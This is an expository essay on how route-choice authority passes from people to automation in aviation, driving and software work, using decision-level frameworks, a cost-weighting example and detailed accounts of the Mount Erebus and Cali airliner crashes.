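# Handing Route Choice from People to Machines in Aviation, Driving and Software Development

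## What choosing a route means and who can hold the authority

Choosing a route means deciding which way to go on a journey or in a job. For a flight, the route is the path between two airports; for a car, it is the roads to a destination; and for a programmer, it is the general approach to a piece of software before any code exists. Machines have long carried out people's decisions. Autopilots hold a heading, cruise control holds a speed, and compilers turn code into a form that a processor can run. Airlines, carmakers and software companies now also let machines make some of the route choices. This gives the machines authority, which is the power to put a decision into effect or stop it. Responsibility for the result often stays with people, so a captain can still answer for a route that a computer picked.

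### A storm across the flight path

Suppose an airliner is flying from Dallas to New York and a line of thunderstorms has grown across its path. The flight management system (FMS), an onboard computer, stores the route as a series of named positions called waypoints and directs the autopilot along them. Someone now has to decide whether to pass north of the line, pass south of it, wait for a gap or land short of New York. This is a strategic decision because it settles the destination or the route. If the flight goes south and a single storm cell is in the way, whether to pass it on the left or right is a tactical decision about a manoeuvre within the chosen route. Turning to the new heading and holding it is execution.

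The captain and the dispatcher share the strategic part. The dispatcher is the airline employee on the ground who plans the flight and, under US rules, shares responsibility for it with the captain. Except in an emergency, an air traffic controller must also clear a new route before the aircraft turns onto it.

The three levels come from the psychologist John Michon, who divided a driver's effort this way in 1985. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for automated driving, builds on his division. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by which roads. Tactical effort covers overtaking, changing lanes and choosing a speed. Operational effort, the lowest level, covers the split-second steering and braking corrections that drivers make without thinking.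 "Execution" is somewhat broader than "operational effort" because it also includes an hour of autopilot flight or running a command on a computer.

There is no sharp line between strategic and tactical decisions. Air traffic specialists tend to separate them by how far ahead they are planning, but a tactical decision can become strategic while it is being carried out. Choosing to pass left or right of that storm cell becomes a choice of airport if the detour grows so long that the aircraft no longer has the fuel to reach New York.

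In a modern cockpit, it is easy to lose sight of the difference between choosing a route and flying it. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes how pilots usually steer and control the climb themselves at takeoff, often hand both jobs to the automation in cruise, and may take either one back for the descent. Researchers call this trading control, as opposed to sharing it, where person and machine work on one function at the same time. Pilots and automation can trade control in this way while the machine chooses nothing about where the aircraft goes. In another of the paper's examples, a crew has set up an automatic landing on one runway when the controller, because of strong winds, sends them to the opposite end, which lacks the equipment for automatic landings. The controller's choice means the pilots have to switch off the autopilot and fly the approach by hand over mountains.

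### Why a car's level does not tell who chose the road

Public discussion of automated cars runs largely on SAE International's six levels:

- Level 0, no driving automation: the driver does everything, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the system either steers or controls speed.
- Level 2, partial driving automation: the system does both, and the driver watches the road and supervises.
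- Level 3, conditional driving automation: the system does all the driving within set conditions, and a person must take over when it asks.
- Level 4, high driving automation: within set conditions the system also gets itself to a safe stop without help.
- Level 5, full driving automation: the system does the same wherever a typically skilled human could drive.

Levels 1 and 2 count as driver assistance in the broad sense, since a human must supervise at all times. Cars at Level 3 and above have an automated driving system.

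The levels measure each party's share of the "dynamic driving task", which SAE International defines to exclude strategic functions such as scheduling the trip and choosing the destination and waypoints. A vehicle's level therefore doesn't show who chose its route. A Level 2 car may follow a navigation app's route under the driver's constant supervision, while a Level 4 shuttle may drive unsupervised around a loop that a transport manager drew on a map. The arrangement varies even within the highest levels. The standard's examples include a delivery vehicle whose dispatcher specifies the roads it may use but not necessarily the routes, and a Level 5 vehicle whose user enters a destination and leaves the navigation to the system.

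SAE International justifies the exclusion on the grounds that strategic choices are "user-determined", even when navigation software partly automates them. It adds that in ride-hailing and delivery fleets the timing, the route and even the destination may be automated, in line with purposes that a dispatcher or fleet company has set. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) likewise describes the user as controlling the strategic tasks, either directly or by defining the automation's objectives. This is a defensible way to keep the technical vocabulary tidy, but it is an inadequate account of authority, because a passenger who types in an address has defined an objective and left the whole route open. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) still uses the same three classes of function, with the general route among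 the strategic ones.

The levels also describe roles as the manufacturer designed them. A driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver under the standard. The designed role is only a starting point for working out who could have refused a bad route, because a person may be assigned a role but be unable to perform it.

### The ladder and the stages

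An older scheme addresses authority more directly. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles, describes ten ways in which a person and a computer can divide a decision. Later authors condensed its table to ten lines. Applied to the storm, the lines read roughly as follows.

| Level | The computer's part |
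|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the crew works out the new route |
| 2 | Lists all the ways around the storm |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the crew |
| 8 | Carries it out and informs the crew only on request |
| 9 | Carries it out and informs the crew only if it decides to |
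| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the crew |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters because it changes what happens when a crew is too busy to answer. The crew keeps the old route at level 5 but gets the new one at level 6. In a paper on definitions of automation in aviation, MITRE, an American research organisation, reports a shorter scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995) that makes the same distinction. In one mode the human must agree to the system's decision, and in the next the human can only veto it.

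The ladder has well-known faults. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) note that the original table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". A flight contains hundreds of such steps, so one system may be at level 4 for the route and level 10 for small movements of the control surfaces, and a single number for the whole aircraft means little. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Johnson and colleagues also question whether the levels are in the right order. Listing options ranks below choosing one, but if the computer filters the list and the crew has no other way of learning what the options are, the computer may have settled the matter at level 2 or 3.

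Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with part of this by splitting the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation. Inagaki gives examples from the cockpit. Information acquisition gathers data, as radar does. Information analysis turns data into something usable, such as an arc on the navigation display that shows where a descent should begin. Decision selection picks an action, and action implementation carries it out. The collision-avoidance system on airliners is highly automated in the first three stages. When it predicts a mid-air collision, it gives the pilots an instruction, such as to climb, which they should begin to follow within five seconds. Inagaki nevertheless places the system at level 4, because the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves and may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong.

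For the storm, an airline might fully automate the radar picture and the forecast, have a computer suggest one new route, and leave the crew to enter it in the FMS. Whether the filtering in the early stages is harmful depends on what the designers foresaw. Inagaki mentions that when sensors detect an engine fire during takeoff, some aircraft delay the fire bell until they reach, for example, 400 feet. Their designers withhold the warning on purpose because they judged that a ringing bell would make that moment worse. The designers of a route planner that drops options from a list may not have thought through the omissions in the same way.

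### Four questions about authority

For judging actual cases, the ladder and the stages reduce to four questions.

Who proposes the route? This includes whoever gathered the data and filtered the options, as well as whoever recommended one. Whose approval is required before anything happens? Who can stop the route once it is under way? Who can undo it in time?

The ladder answers the first two fairly well and the others badly. Johnson and colleagues point out that the 1978 table had functions for selecting, approving and starting an action and none for stopping one, even though level 6 in the original wording had the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Undoing is different again. A car that stops on an empty road has usually dealt with its bad route. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so whoever rejects its route has to supply another one while there is still fuel to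 fly it. The condition is a comparison of times:

time to notice + time to decide + time to reverse < time until harm

Suppose the southern route leads into new storms 25 minutes ahead. The dispatcher notices after 10 minutes, needs 5 to agree on a change with the captain and the controller, and the aircraft needs another 15 to get clear. That adds up to 30 minutes, five more than they have, so nobody could undo the decision in time even though everyone involved had the authority to do so.

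Researchers have also drawn up autonomy scales for AI agents, including coding agents (AI systems that plan and carry out software work by editing files and running commands), and these scales show the same gap. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Unlike the SAE levels, this scale covers strategic choice. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it, an operator keeps charge of long-term planning, but when the user is a consultant, the agent takes the initiative in planning as well. At the highest level, the observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Whether the observer can repair anything afterwards is uncertain, and Feng and colleagues list what happens after the switch is pressed as an open design question. For the approver, one level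 below, their open question is how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless.

Much of this work still uses Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 ladder as its reference point. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels by four dimensions of authority and matches each level to a range of rungs on the ladder. The need for ranges suggests that a single scale only loosely fits what it is meant to measure.

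### A route as a sum of costs

A machine that chooses a route needs some way of ranking the candidates, and the common one is to add up costs. The planner treats the map as a network of points with segments between them, gives every segment a cost, and searches for the path with the lowest total. Stolz (2020), in *Automated Driving*, describes the strategic layer of an automated car in these terms: given a start and a target, it finds the optimal route by a graph search on an existing street map. A simple version of the cost is

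cost of a route = Σ over its segments of (a × time + b × fuel + c × penalty)

where the penalty stands for anything undesirable that the data record, such as tolls or forecast turbulence, and a, b and c are weights that state how much each item matters.

Take two ways around the storm, with invented but plausible numbers. The northern route has a segment of 40 minutes that burns 1.6 tonnes of fuel, and then one of 50 minutes and 2.0 tonnes that skirts the storm and carries 10 penalty points. The southern route has segments of 60 and 45 minutes, burning 2.4 and 1.8 tonnes, with no penalty points on either. Let a minute cost 1 and a tonne of fuel cost 10. Then

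north = (40 + 16) + (50 + 20 + 10c) = 126 + 10c

south = (60 + 24) + (45 + 18) = 147

The two are equal when c is 2.1. Below that the planner picks the northern route, and above it the southern one. The weather, aircraft and map are the same in both cases. Someone in an office who changes c from 1 to 3 has rerouted the flight and every later flight in similar conditions, possibly without thinking of it as a decision about routes. This lends some support to the idea that users control automation by defining its objectives. The answer to "who proposes?" must also include whoever set the weights, who is often neither the pilot nor the dispatcher.

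Now suppose a second line of storms has grown across the southern route since the last weather update, so the data don't include it. An up-to-date forecast would give it 20 penalty points.

| Weight c | North | South, as computed | South, with the missing storms | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 147 | 167 | North |
| 3 | 156 | 147 | 207 | South |
| 10 | 226 | 147 | 347 | South |

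The planner's sum does not include the missing storms, so running the search again on the same data gives the same answer. Making the planner more cautious does not help, and in this example it does harm. As c rises, the recorded hazard on the northern route raises that route's total while the southern route stays at 147, so the planner chooses the dangerous southern route by a growing margin. Engineers call this brittleness, meaning that a system performs well in the situations its designers foresaw and fails sharply in others.

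A dispatcher with the power to approve would see 147 against 156 and correctly find nothing wrong with the arithmetic. Catching the error takes a separate source of information, such as a newer radar picture or a report from a crew already in the area, and the time and inclination to consult it. An approver who sees only what the planner saw therefore adds very little protection. People are not always inclined to check other sources, either. Researchers have tested pilots for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without weighing the evidence against it, by showing them computer-suggested routes.

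### The same choice in software

Programmers also choose routes, though they do not usually call them that. Suppose an online shop's order page takes eight seconds to load and its owner wants it faster. One approach is to store a copy of the page's contents and refresh it every ten minutes. That takes an afternoon, but customers will sometimes see items that have just sold out. The other is to reorganise the database so that the page can fetch its contents quickly every time. That takes a week and involves moving live customer data, but it leaves the shop with a better system. Choosing between the two is the strategic decision. Within the first approach, deciding where to keep the stored copy is tactical, and editing the files and running the tests are execution.

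Much of the cost sum carries over. Working time replaces flying time, the price of running the agent replaces the price of fuel, and the risk of breaking something counts as a penalty. If the shop has a big sale tomorrow, time gets more weight and the stored copy becomes the better choice. Here too, the sum can miss a hazard. Perhaps the warehouse runs an old, undocumented program that reads the order database directly. A coding agent that compares the two approaches from the shop's own files would have no reason to look for that program, and reorganising the database would break it. The four questions apply as well, and the answers depend on where in the work a person has a say. An approval prompt, which asks someone to allow one action such as running a command, may come long after the agent has chosen to reorganise the database.

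The analogy is weak in several places. An airline's planner chooses from a finite set of waypoints on a map that somebody else has surveyed, but a codebase has no such map. A possible approach does not exist until a person or machine thinks of it, so the best one may be missing from the comparison. Each edit also changes how much work the next one will take. Estimates are poor because a programmer often learns how much work an approach involves only by trying it.

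More seriously, the goal itself may be unclear. The crew and the planner agree on what arriving in New York means. In software, someone who asks for a faster page may really want fewer customers to give up before they pay, and a confusing payment form could be part of the problem too. An agent can then choose an excellent route to the wrong goal, and no cost formula will reveal the mistake, because the formula only compares routes to a goal that has already been set.

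A programmer can have two approaches built side by side on separate copies of the code and keep the better one, which an airline cannot do with a flight. Version control, which records every past state of the files, also makes many mistakes easy to reverse, but it cannot recall an email or restore deleted customer data that nobody backed up.

### When a handover is premature

A handover of route choice was premature if three things were all true. The machine lacked something the decision needed, such as data, skill or a correct statement of the goal. The people left in charge could not catch its errors in time. And those who made the handover could have known both when they made it.

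Each condition is necessary. If the dispatcher has a live radar picture and half an hour to spare, a planner with stale weather data is only a nuisance. A handover may also be sound when people cannot catch the machine's errors, provided the machine makes few enough of them, but the decision then depends heavily on the evidence about the machine. The last condition separates a bad decision from bad luck. If the airline knew that its weather feed updated once an hour and that storm lines can form faster than that, the handover in the example was premature. If the feed had been reliable for ten years and failed that afternoon without warning, the handover probably was not premature, even though the flight would have been the same for the passengers.

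A system's position on the ladder does not settle who should hold authority. Inagaki notes that giving a computer the final say may conflict with the principle that humans should keep final authority over automation, and argues that resolving the conflict requires models, simulations and experiments because qualitative discussion cannot do it. The test above can use such evidence, since we can measure how often a planner errs and how long a dispatcher takes to notice.

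The danger in applying it is hindsight. After an aircraft has flown into a storm, the memo that mentioned the hourly weather feed looks like an obvious warning, but when it was written it was mixed in with forty others about things that never went wrong. The record is biased too, because investigators write long reports on crashes, while hardly anybody writes up the thousands of flights that the same planner routed well or the bad routes that people chose before the planner existed. Cases picked because they ended badly can show how a handover fails, but not how often handovers fail.

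A handover can be judged with some discipline. The evidence should date from before it took place, such as trial results, the maker's stated limits, earlier near misses and objections from staff. The machine's choices should be compared with those of whoever would otherwise have chosen the route, not with perfect ones. Outcomes, good or bad, should count for little, since a flight that happened to pass between unrecorded storms was as badly routed as one that hit them.

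"Could have known" also has to cover knowledge that was easy to get but that nobody looked for. The airline could have replayed the previous summer's storms through its planner, using weather data an hour old, and counted how often the chosen route ran into weather the data didn't show. Ignorance is a poor defence if that check would have taken a week. It is a much stronger defence if the check would have taken five years of flying, and the harder question then is whether the airline should have kept a person choosing the routes in the meantime.

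## Stored flight routes and the crashes at Mount Erebus and Cali

An airliner's route is usually stored in a computer before the crew sees it. For each regular destination, airline staff keep a standard list of waypoints in a computer on the ground, with the latitude and longitude of each point and the heading and distance to the next. Shortly before departure, they add the details that change daily, such as winds, cruising altitudes and fuel. The pilots receive the result as a flight plan, load the waypoints into the aircraft's computer and check them. They can then let the autopilot fly from one waypoint to the next. People can intervene at any stage, but they mostly rely on what the previous stage produced.

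In Antarctica in 1979 and in Colombia in 1995, crews flew airworthy aircraft into mountains because the stored route differed from the one they had in mind.

### From the airline's computer to the autopilot

The DC-10, a long-range jet of the 1970s, found its way by inertial navigation, which works out an aircraft's position from its own movements. The New Zealand Royal Commission's *The Crash on Mount Erebus, Antarctica, of a DC10 Aircraft* (1981) describes the equipment in detail. Three separate sensor units recorded every acceleration from the moment the aircraft left its parking place, and a computer averaged their results five times a second. Near suitable ground stations, radio signals could correct the average. Over the open ocean nothing corrected it, so the possible error grew with time. The stated limit was 2 nautical miles per hour of flight with one unit, 1.414 with two and 1.153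 with three. (All miles in this section are nautical miles, of 1.85 kilometres.) The figures closely follow the usual rule for averaging independent errors:

error per hour = 2 / √(number of units)

After the five-hour flight from Auckland to Antarctica, a DC-10 could be about 6 miles off its track. Pilots who flew such distances found that the error was usually about a mile, which was better than a human navigator could expect to manage, and airlines stopped carrying navigators. But averaging three units does not protect against a wrong waypoint, because all three guide the aircraft to the same coordinates.

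The Boeing 757, a 1980s jet, had a full flight management system. According to Aeronautica Civil's *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996), the Colombian aviation authority's account of the second crash, this added a worldwide navigation database and data on the aircraft's performance. The database held the positions and frequencies of radio beacons, the locations of airports and the standard procedures for approaching them. The performance data let the computer manage engine power and descent as well as direction. A screen in front of each pilot showed the route ahead as a magenta line on a map. Jeppesen Sanderson, a company that publishes paper charts for pilots, compiled the database under an industry coding standard called ARINC 424 and updated it regularly.

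On its scheduled routes, Air New Zealand loaded the DC-10's waypoints from a tape cassette. On unscheduled flights, the pilots typed in each latitude and longitude by hand and could compare the numbers with a map. A 757 pilot could instead type a beacon's short code, and the database would supply the coordinates. This was faster and avoided many typing errors, but the crew had to check that the code retrieved the beacon they intended.

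Crews of both aircraft could also choose where the autopilot got its directions. In heading select mode, the pilot dials in a compass heading and the autopilot holds it until the pilot dials in another. The pilot has to keep deciding where to go next, and needs to know where the aircraft is to do so. In navigation mode, or nav mode, the autopilot follows the stored path and turns at each waypoint, whether or not anyone has thought about the turn. The pilots make their main decision about the route earlier, when they accept the list of waypoints. A mistake in the list can go unnoticed for hours, because the aircraft follows the list accurately and the instruments show it exactly on track.

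### A waypoint moved by 27 miles

Air New Zealand's flight TE 901 left Auckland on the morning of 28 November 1979 to show 237 passengers Antarctica from the air. The last southbound leg ran 337 miles from Cape Hallett to a waypoint near McMurdo Station, an American research base. Aircraft normally reach the base by flying down McMurdo Sound, a flat stretch of sea ice about 40 miles wide. Mount Erebus, a 12,450-foot volcano, stands on Ross Island, along the eastern side of the Sound. Flight TE 901 hit the volcano's lower slopes, and all 257 people on board died.

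The final waypoint had moved three times in under three years, according to evidence that the New Zealand Royal Commission heard.

| When | Longitude of the waypoint | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| February 1977 | 166°48′ E | The landing strip |
| October 1977 | 166°41′ E | A radio beacon near the base |
| 1978 | 164°48′ E | A point in the Sound, about 25 miles west of the beacon |
| 28 November 1979, about 1:40 a.m. | 166°58′ E | A military radio beacon near the base |

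The airline's chief navigator testified that he had entered the 1978 position by mistake, typing 164 instead of 166 when he first put the route into the ground computer. He said he then missed the error when he compared the screen with his worksheet. Lawyers assisting the inquiry suspected that the navigation staff had moved the point on purpose, to match the track that military aircraft used down the Sound. Either way, the stored route was safe for about fourteen months and agreed with the charts that the airline showed its pilots.

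The last change began when a captain named Simpson flew to McMurdo on 14 November and noticed that the waypoint lay about 27 miles west of the military beacon. He suggested that the airline tell its crews about the distance. Captain R. T. Johnson, who received the suggestion, testified that he took it as a report of an error. He said he believed the stored waypoint was already close to the base, so moving it to the beacon would shift the track by only 2.1 miles and nobody needed to tell the next crew. Simpson denied having reported an error. Justice Peter Mahon, who conducted the inquiry, thought it more likely that Johnson and the navigation staff knew the true distance and that someone then forgot to tell the crew.

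The change looked small on paper because only two digits differed. A minute of longitude is one nautical mile at the equator and narrows towards the poles, so at the latitude of McMurdo

166°58′ − 164°48′ = 130 minutes of longitude

130 × cos 77.9° ≈ 27 miles

The old track ran down the middle of the Sound. The new one ran straight at Mount Erebus.

Captain Jim Collins had seen the old coordinates at a briefing on 9 November and noted them down. The airline gave its Antarctic crews no topographical map with the track drawn on it, so on the evening of 27 November he plotted the route on an atlas and, Mahon concluded, almost certainly on a map as well. A few hours later the airline changed the coordinates in its ground computer. In the morning the crew correctly typed the new coordinates into the aircraft, but Collins had checked the route using the old ones.

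Other safeguards also failed to reveal the changed waypoint. The crew could confirm the navigation system's accuracy in flight at the Balleny Islands and again at Cape Hallett, but both places come before the altered leg, so these checks tested the sensors and not the final waypoint. American controllers at McMurdo had plotted the coordinates from an earlier flight plan and might have noticed new ones, but the plan that Air New Zealand radioed to them that morning had the word "McMurdo" in place of the final coordinates. The airline blamed a wrongly typed symbol, an explanation that Mahon found very difficult to accept.

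About 40 miles from McMurdo, Collins found a wide gap in the clouds. He switched to heading select, flew two descending circles from 17,000 feet to 3,000 feet, and then armed nav mode again. In the terms used earlier for the Dallas flight, he made a tactical decision himself and then let the aircraft resume following a strategic one that somebody else had made. The aircraft rejoined the stored track and flew level at 260 knots, in clear air beneath the cloud. At about 12:50 p.m. it struck the mountain about 1,500 feet above sea level. Unbroken cloud above unbroken snow had produced a whiteout, an illusion in which a rising white slope looks like flat ground. Nothing on the cockpit recording suggests that any of the five people on the flight deck saw the mountain.

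### The inspector and the judge

Ron Chippindale, New Zealand's chief inspector of air accidents, published his report in June 1980. The New Zealand Royal Commission quotes its finding that the probable cause was "the decision of the captain to continue the flight at low level" towards an area where the surface and horizon were hard to make out, when the crew was not certain of its position. Chippindale also criticised the airline and the aviation regulator, but he did not count their failings as the cause. He knew about the changed coordinates and found no evidence that they had misled the crew.

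Mahon reached nearly the opposite conclusion in April 1981. He listed ten circumstances, each necessary for the crash, and judged two blameworthy. The airline had not given the crew a map showing the track, a failing the regulator shared, and had changed the track without telling them. He called the unannounced change the dominant cause and found that no crew error had contributed.

The disagreement came partly from the form of the reports. Chippindale followed an international format under which, as Mahon understood it, investigators usually select the act or omission closest in time to the crash. This makes them more likely to name the crew as the cause, because anyone who altered a database did so hours or months earlier. The two men also disagreed about whether the pilots thought they knew where they were, and on this the evidence supports Mahon. Collins is unlikely to have returned the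 aircraft to nav mode at low altitude unless he believed the stored track was safe. Chippindale had relied partly on remarks in the cockpit recording, including one about the weather being "a bit thick" that somebody had apparently addressed to "Bert". Nobody on the flight deck was called Bert, and both Mahon and a recording specialist in Washington found the phrase unintelligible.

The airline's best argument was that the crew had flown below the 16,000-foot minimum the regulator had approved for the approach to Ross Island. Mahon agreed that an aircraft at that height would have cleared the mountain on any track. But he rejected the argument because the airline had briefed its captains that they could descend to any height the American controllers approved. It had also distributed almost a million copies of a publication in which a passenger described cruising at about 3,000 feet. This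 defends the crew well, but it makes the airline's position worse, because a minimum altitude protects people who are mistaken about their route, and the airline had abandoned that protection without replacing it.

Mahon's decision to clear the crew of all blame is more open to question than his finding on the cause. The new longitude was on their flight plan, and comparing it with the captain's notes would have taken a minute. But the airline's own line pilots testified that crews were entitled to trust standard coordinates because the company notified them of any change. That procedure depends on crews receiving the notice, and this crew did not receive one.

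Mahon also concluded that airline executives and witnesses had organised a false account for the inquiry, and he ordered the airline to pay NZ$150,000 towards the inquiry's costs. New Zealand's Court of Appeal quashed the costs order in December 1981. In 1983 the Privy Council in London, then the country's highest court, dismissed Mahon's appeal. It held that he had no evidence of an organised deception and had not given the people he accused a fair chance to answer. Neither court set aside his findings on why the aircraft crashed, and the Privy Council accepted that his work had cleared the two pilots of negligence.

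The inertial navigation system was accurate enough for the flight. After five hours without a radio correction, the aircraft hit the mountain only 1.2 miles from its programmed track. But nobody was required to show the crew where that track went. The airline could have recognised this weakness beforehand and fixed it by drawing the track on a map in pencil. It had also stopped following a rule that required captains to make a supervised flight to the region first, and in October 1979 the regulator agreed to drop the rule. Collins had never been to Antarctica. Mahon thought that if Collins had been there before, he would very probably have recognised Beaufort Island from the aircraft and realised that the track had changed.

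### One letter at Cali

American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali in Colombia on the night of 20 December 1995. Cali's airport lies in a long, narrow north-south valley between mountains as high as 14,000 feet. The airport had no radar, so the controller knew the aircraft's position only from what the crew told him. The captain had flown there 13 times, but the first officer, who was at the controls, had never been.

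The Tulua beacon, about 33 miles north of Cali's airport, marks the start of the approach from the north. The Rozo beacon is about 2 miles north of the runway, and the Cali beacon is 7.5 miles south of the airport. The crew expected to fly past the airport, turn round and land northwards on runway 01, and had already entered that approach in the FMS. A timed cockpit transcript is in Aeronautica Civil's *Controlled Flight into Terrain, American Airlines Flight 965*, a fuller copy of the official report.

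| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:59 | The controller clears the flight to the Cali beacon and asks for a report at Tulua |
| 21:35:28 | The captain says he has entered a direct course to Cali |
| 21:36:31 | The controller offers runway 19, which the crew can approach straight from the north |
| 21:36:40 | The captain accepts |
| 21:37:29 | The captain asks to fly direct to Rozo, and the controller agrees |
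| 21:38:49 | The first officer asks where they are |
| 21:39:54 | The captain tells him to turn right immediately |
| 21:40:56 | The captain suggests going direct to Rozo |
| 21:41:15 | The ground proximity warning sounds |
| 21:41:28 | The recording ends |

The trouble began with the direct course to Cali. The controller expected the aircraft to pass over Tulua on the way. The captain read the clearance back as "direct", the controller confirmed it, and the captain entered a direct course in the flight management system. In this version of the software, that removed every waypoint between the aircraft and its new destination, so Tulua, where the crew had to report next, disappeared from the map. Boeing had already developed a change that kept such waypoints displayed, but American Airlines' aircraft did not have it.

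The offer of runway 19 made Tulua far more important. The flight was running late, and the captain was worried about the cabin crew's legal rest period before the next day's departure. He asked whether the first officer wanted the straight-in approach. "We'll have to scramble to get down. We can do it," the first officer replied. Within a few minutes, they had to find and study another chart, reprogram the FMS, recalculate speeds and altitudes, and descend faster. Aeronautica Civil found no sign that either pilot later reconsidered the decision.

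The next entry made the aircraft turn. The approach chart marked Rozo with the letter R, and one of the pilots typed R into the FMS. The computer listed 12 beacons with that code, nearest first. The one at the top was Romeo, near Bogotá, some 130 miles to the east-northeast. Rozo was not on the list. The Colombian government had given both beacons the letter R, and both used the same radio frequency, but the database could not hold two entries under one code for the same type of beacon in the same country. Jeppesen had assigned R to Romeo because Bogotá was the larger city, and had stored Rozo under its full name, so a pilot could find it only by typing R-O-Z-O.

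A check would probably have caught the mistake. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, the map showed a dashed white line pointing off the screen towards the east-northeast. The line turned solid magenta only after someone pressed the execute button. American Airlines required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before pressing it. Aeronautica Civil concluded that the pilot who made the entry did neither. The flight recorder did not store what pilots typed into the FMS, so investigators could not establish which pilot had made the entry.

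The aircraft turned left and flew roughly east for about a minute while descending. The crew noticed that something was wrong but could not work out what. They were looking for Tulua ahead of them, but it was already behind them, where the display did not show it. The controller later told investigators that one of the captain's radio requests made no sense to him. He said he would have questioned a Spanish-speaking crew more closely, but his English was not good enough to do so with this crew.

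The recording ended 159 seconds after the first officer's question at 21:38:49. The captain ordered the decisive right turn 65 seconds after the question, leaving 94 seconds. That might have been enough if the turn had been the right remedy, but the aircraft had gone so far east that the direct way back to the runway's centreline crossed a mountain ridge. The crew turned back but kept descending. Levelling off or climbing at the first sign of confusion would have given them time to sort out the route, and they could have done either without knowing where they were.

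When the warning sounded, the first officer applied full power and raised the nose. Neither pilot remembered that the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that increase drag, were still out from the hurried descent. The aircraft struck trees at about 8,900 feet, near the top of the ridge. An initial performance study estimated that if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes one second after starting to climb, the aircraft could have passed 150 feet above the point of impact and might have cleared the ridge. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

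### What the Cali investigators changed and whom they blamed

All four probable causes in the official report concern the crew. The pilots planned and flew the approach badly and used the automation inadequately, continued it despite many signs that they should stop, lost track of the terrain and the beacons, and failed to go back to basic radio navigation when the FMS became confusing. Aeronautica Civil listed the deleted waypoints and the difference in naming only as contributing factors, along with the crew's hurry and the speedbrakes.

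The chart and the FMS also used different names for two points on the approach to runway 19, which were D-21 and D-16 on the chart but CF19 and FF19 in the FMS. Jeppesen had supplied both versions, following government requirements for the charts and the ARINC standard for the database. A pilot in a hurry had to match one set of names to the other, and the airline had not told its crews that R could mean one beacon on the chart and another in the FMS.

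According to the report, the captain kept typing because pilots had learned in training that the FMS either works or fails completely. Since the screens were working, he could reasonably assume that he was using the computer incorrectly and that another attempt would solve the problem. The investigators also cited research showing that people rely more on an automated system as their trust in it grows. Years of accurate navigation had given this crew good reason to trust the FMS, but that record was little evidence that R meant Rozo.

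Most of Aeronautica Civil's 17 recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were meant to make such errors visible. It asked for displays that matched the charts as closely as possible, software that kept the intermediate waypoints, and terrain on both charts and screens. It wanted Jeppesen to tell airlines about every difference in naming, and airlines to teach pilots the logic of the database and when to stop using the FMS. It also asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, to set a single worldwide standard for navigation database suppliers. In 2000, the FAA adopted a rule requiring US airliners to carry warning systems with a stored terrain map, which can alert a crew earlier than the equipment on Flight 965 could.

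American Airlines later sued Jeppesen and Honeywell, the maker of the flight management computer, to recover part of what it had paid to victims' families. In June 2000 a federal jury in Miami assigned 75 percent of the fault to the airline, 17 percent to Jeppesen and 8 percent to Honeywell. Such percentages divide financial liability and are a poor measure of cause, but the jury did recognise that the database and the software helped to produce the error.

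Whether anyone could have known in advance is harder to judge at Cali than at Mount Erebus. Boeing's software change shows that somebody had seen a reason to keep the waypoints on the screen. There had also been a similar crash in 1992, when the crew of a Thai Airways Airbus flew into a mountain near Kathmandu while trying to recover their position from the FMS. American Airlines had used that crash in training that reached more than 95 percent of its pilots, probably including these two, and its flight plan for Cali noted critical terrain during the descent. The airline knew about the general danger and had tried to deal with it by telling pilots to be careful. Aeronautica Civil concluded that such advice may not affect what crews do when they most need it. Relying on the FMS for a last-minute change of route between mountains, with no terrain on the display, was probably premature, though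 using it in general was not.

### Authority without knowledge of the route

Unlike later planning tools, neither computer suggested routes. An office chose the fatal waypoint at Mount Erebus, and a pilot chose the one at Cali. Both systems look modest on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder because they carried out a route only after a person had approved it. Each captain could have refused the route, switched to heading select or climbed away at any time. These powers were of little use because the computers held different routes from the ones the crews had approved, which were a line down the Sound for Collins and a course to Rozo for the crew of Flight 965.

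As with the dispatcher and the missing storms, another approval step would have helped little without a separate source of information. Collins would have learned nothing by checking the final waypoint against the name "McMurdo" a second time, but comparing it with a map of the ground or the coordinates from an earlier flight would have exposed the change. At Cali, the pilots could have noticed the problem on the map display when the dashed line briefly pointed the wrong way, but only if they had stopped to look.

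Despite these failures, the systems brought large improvements. In March 1980, European air traffic authorities ran a test in which a DC-10 flew about 3,000 miles from Abidjan in West Africa to Paris, mostly without radio corrections. According to figures that the New Zealand Royal Commission obtained, the plane's three inertial units were out on arrival by an average of about 1 mile in one direction and 2 in the other. The later FMS could also calculate a descent more quickly and accurately than any pilot, tune the radio beacons automatically, and show two pilots a picture of the route that earlier crews had to build in their heads. Experiments are needed to find out whether pilots lose the ability to build that picture themselves, and reports on two crashes cannot settle whether handing this work to machines was worthwhile.

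*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by an FAA-sponsored working group, examined 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports from pilots and others, and observers' records from the cockpits of more than 9,000 ordinary flights. According to the Associated Press's 2011 account of a draft, pilots had trouble flying manually or made mistakes with the automated controls in more than 60 percent of the accidents and 30 percent of the major incidents.

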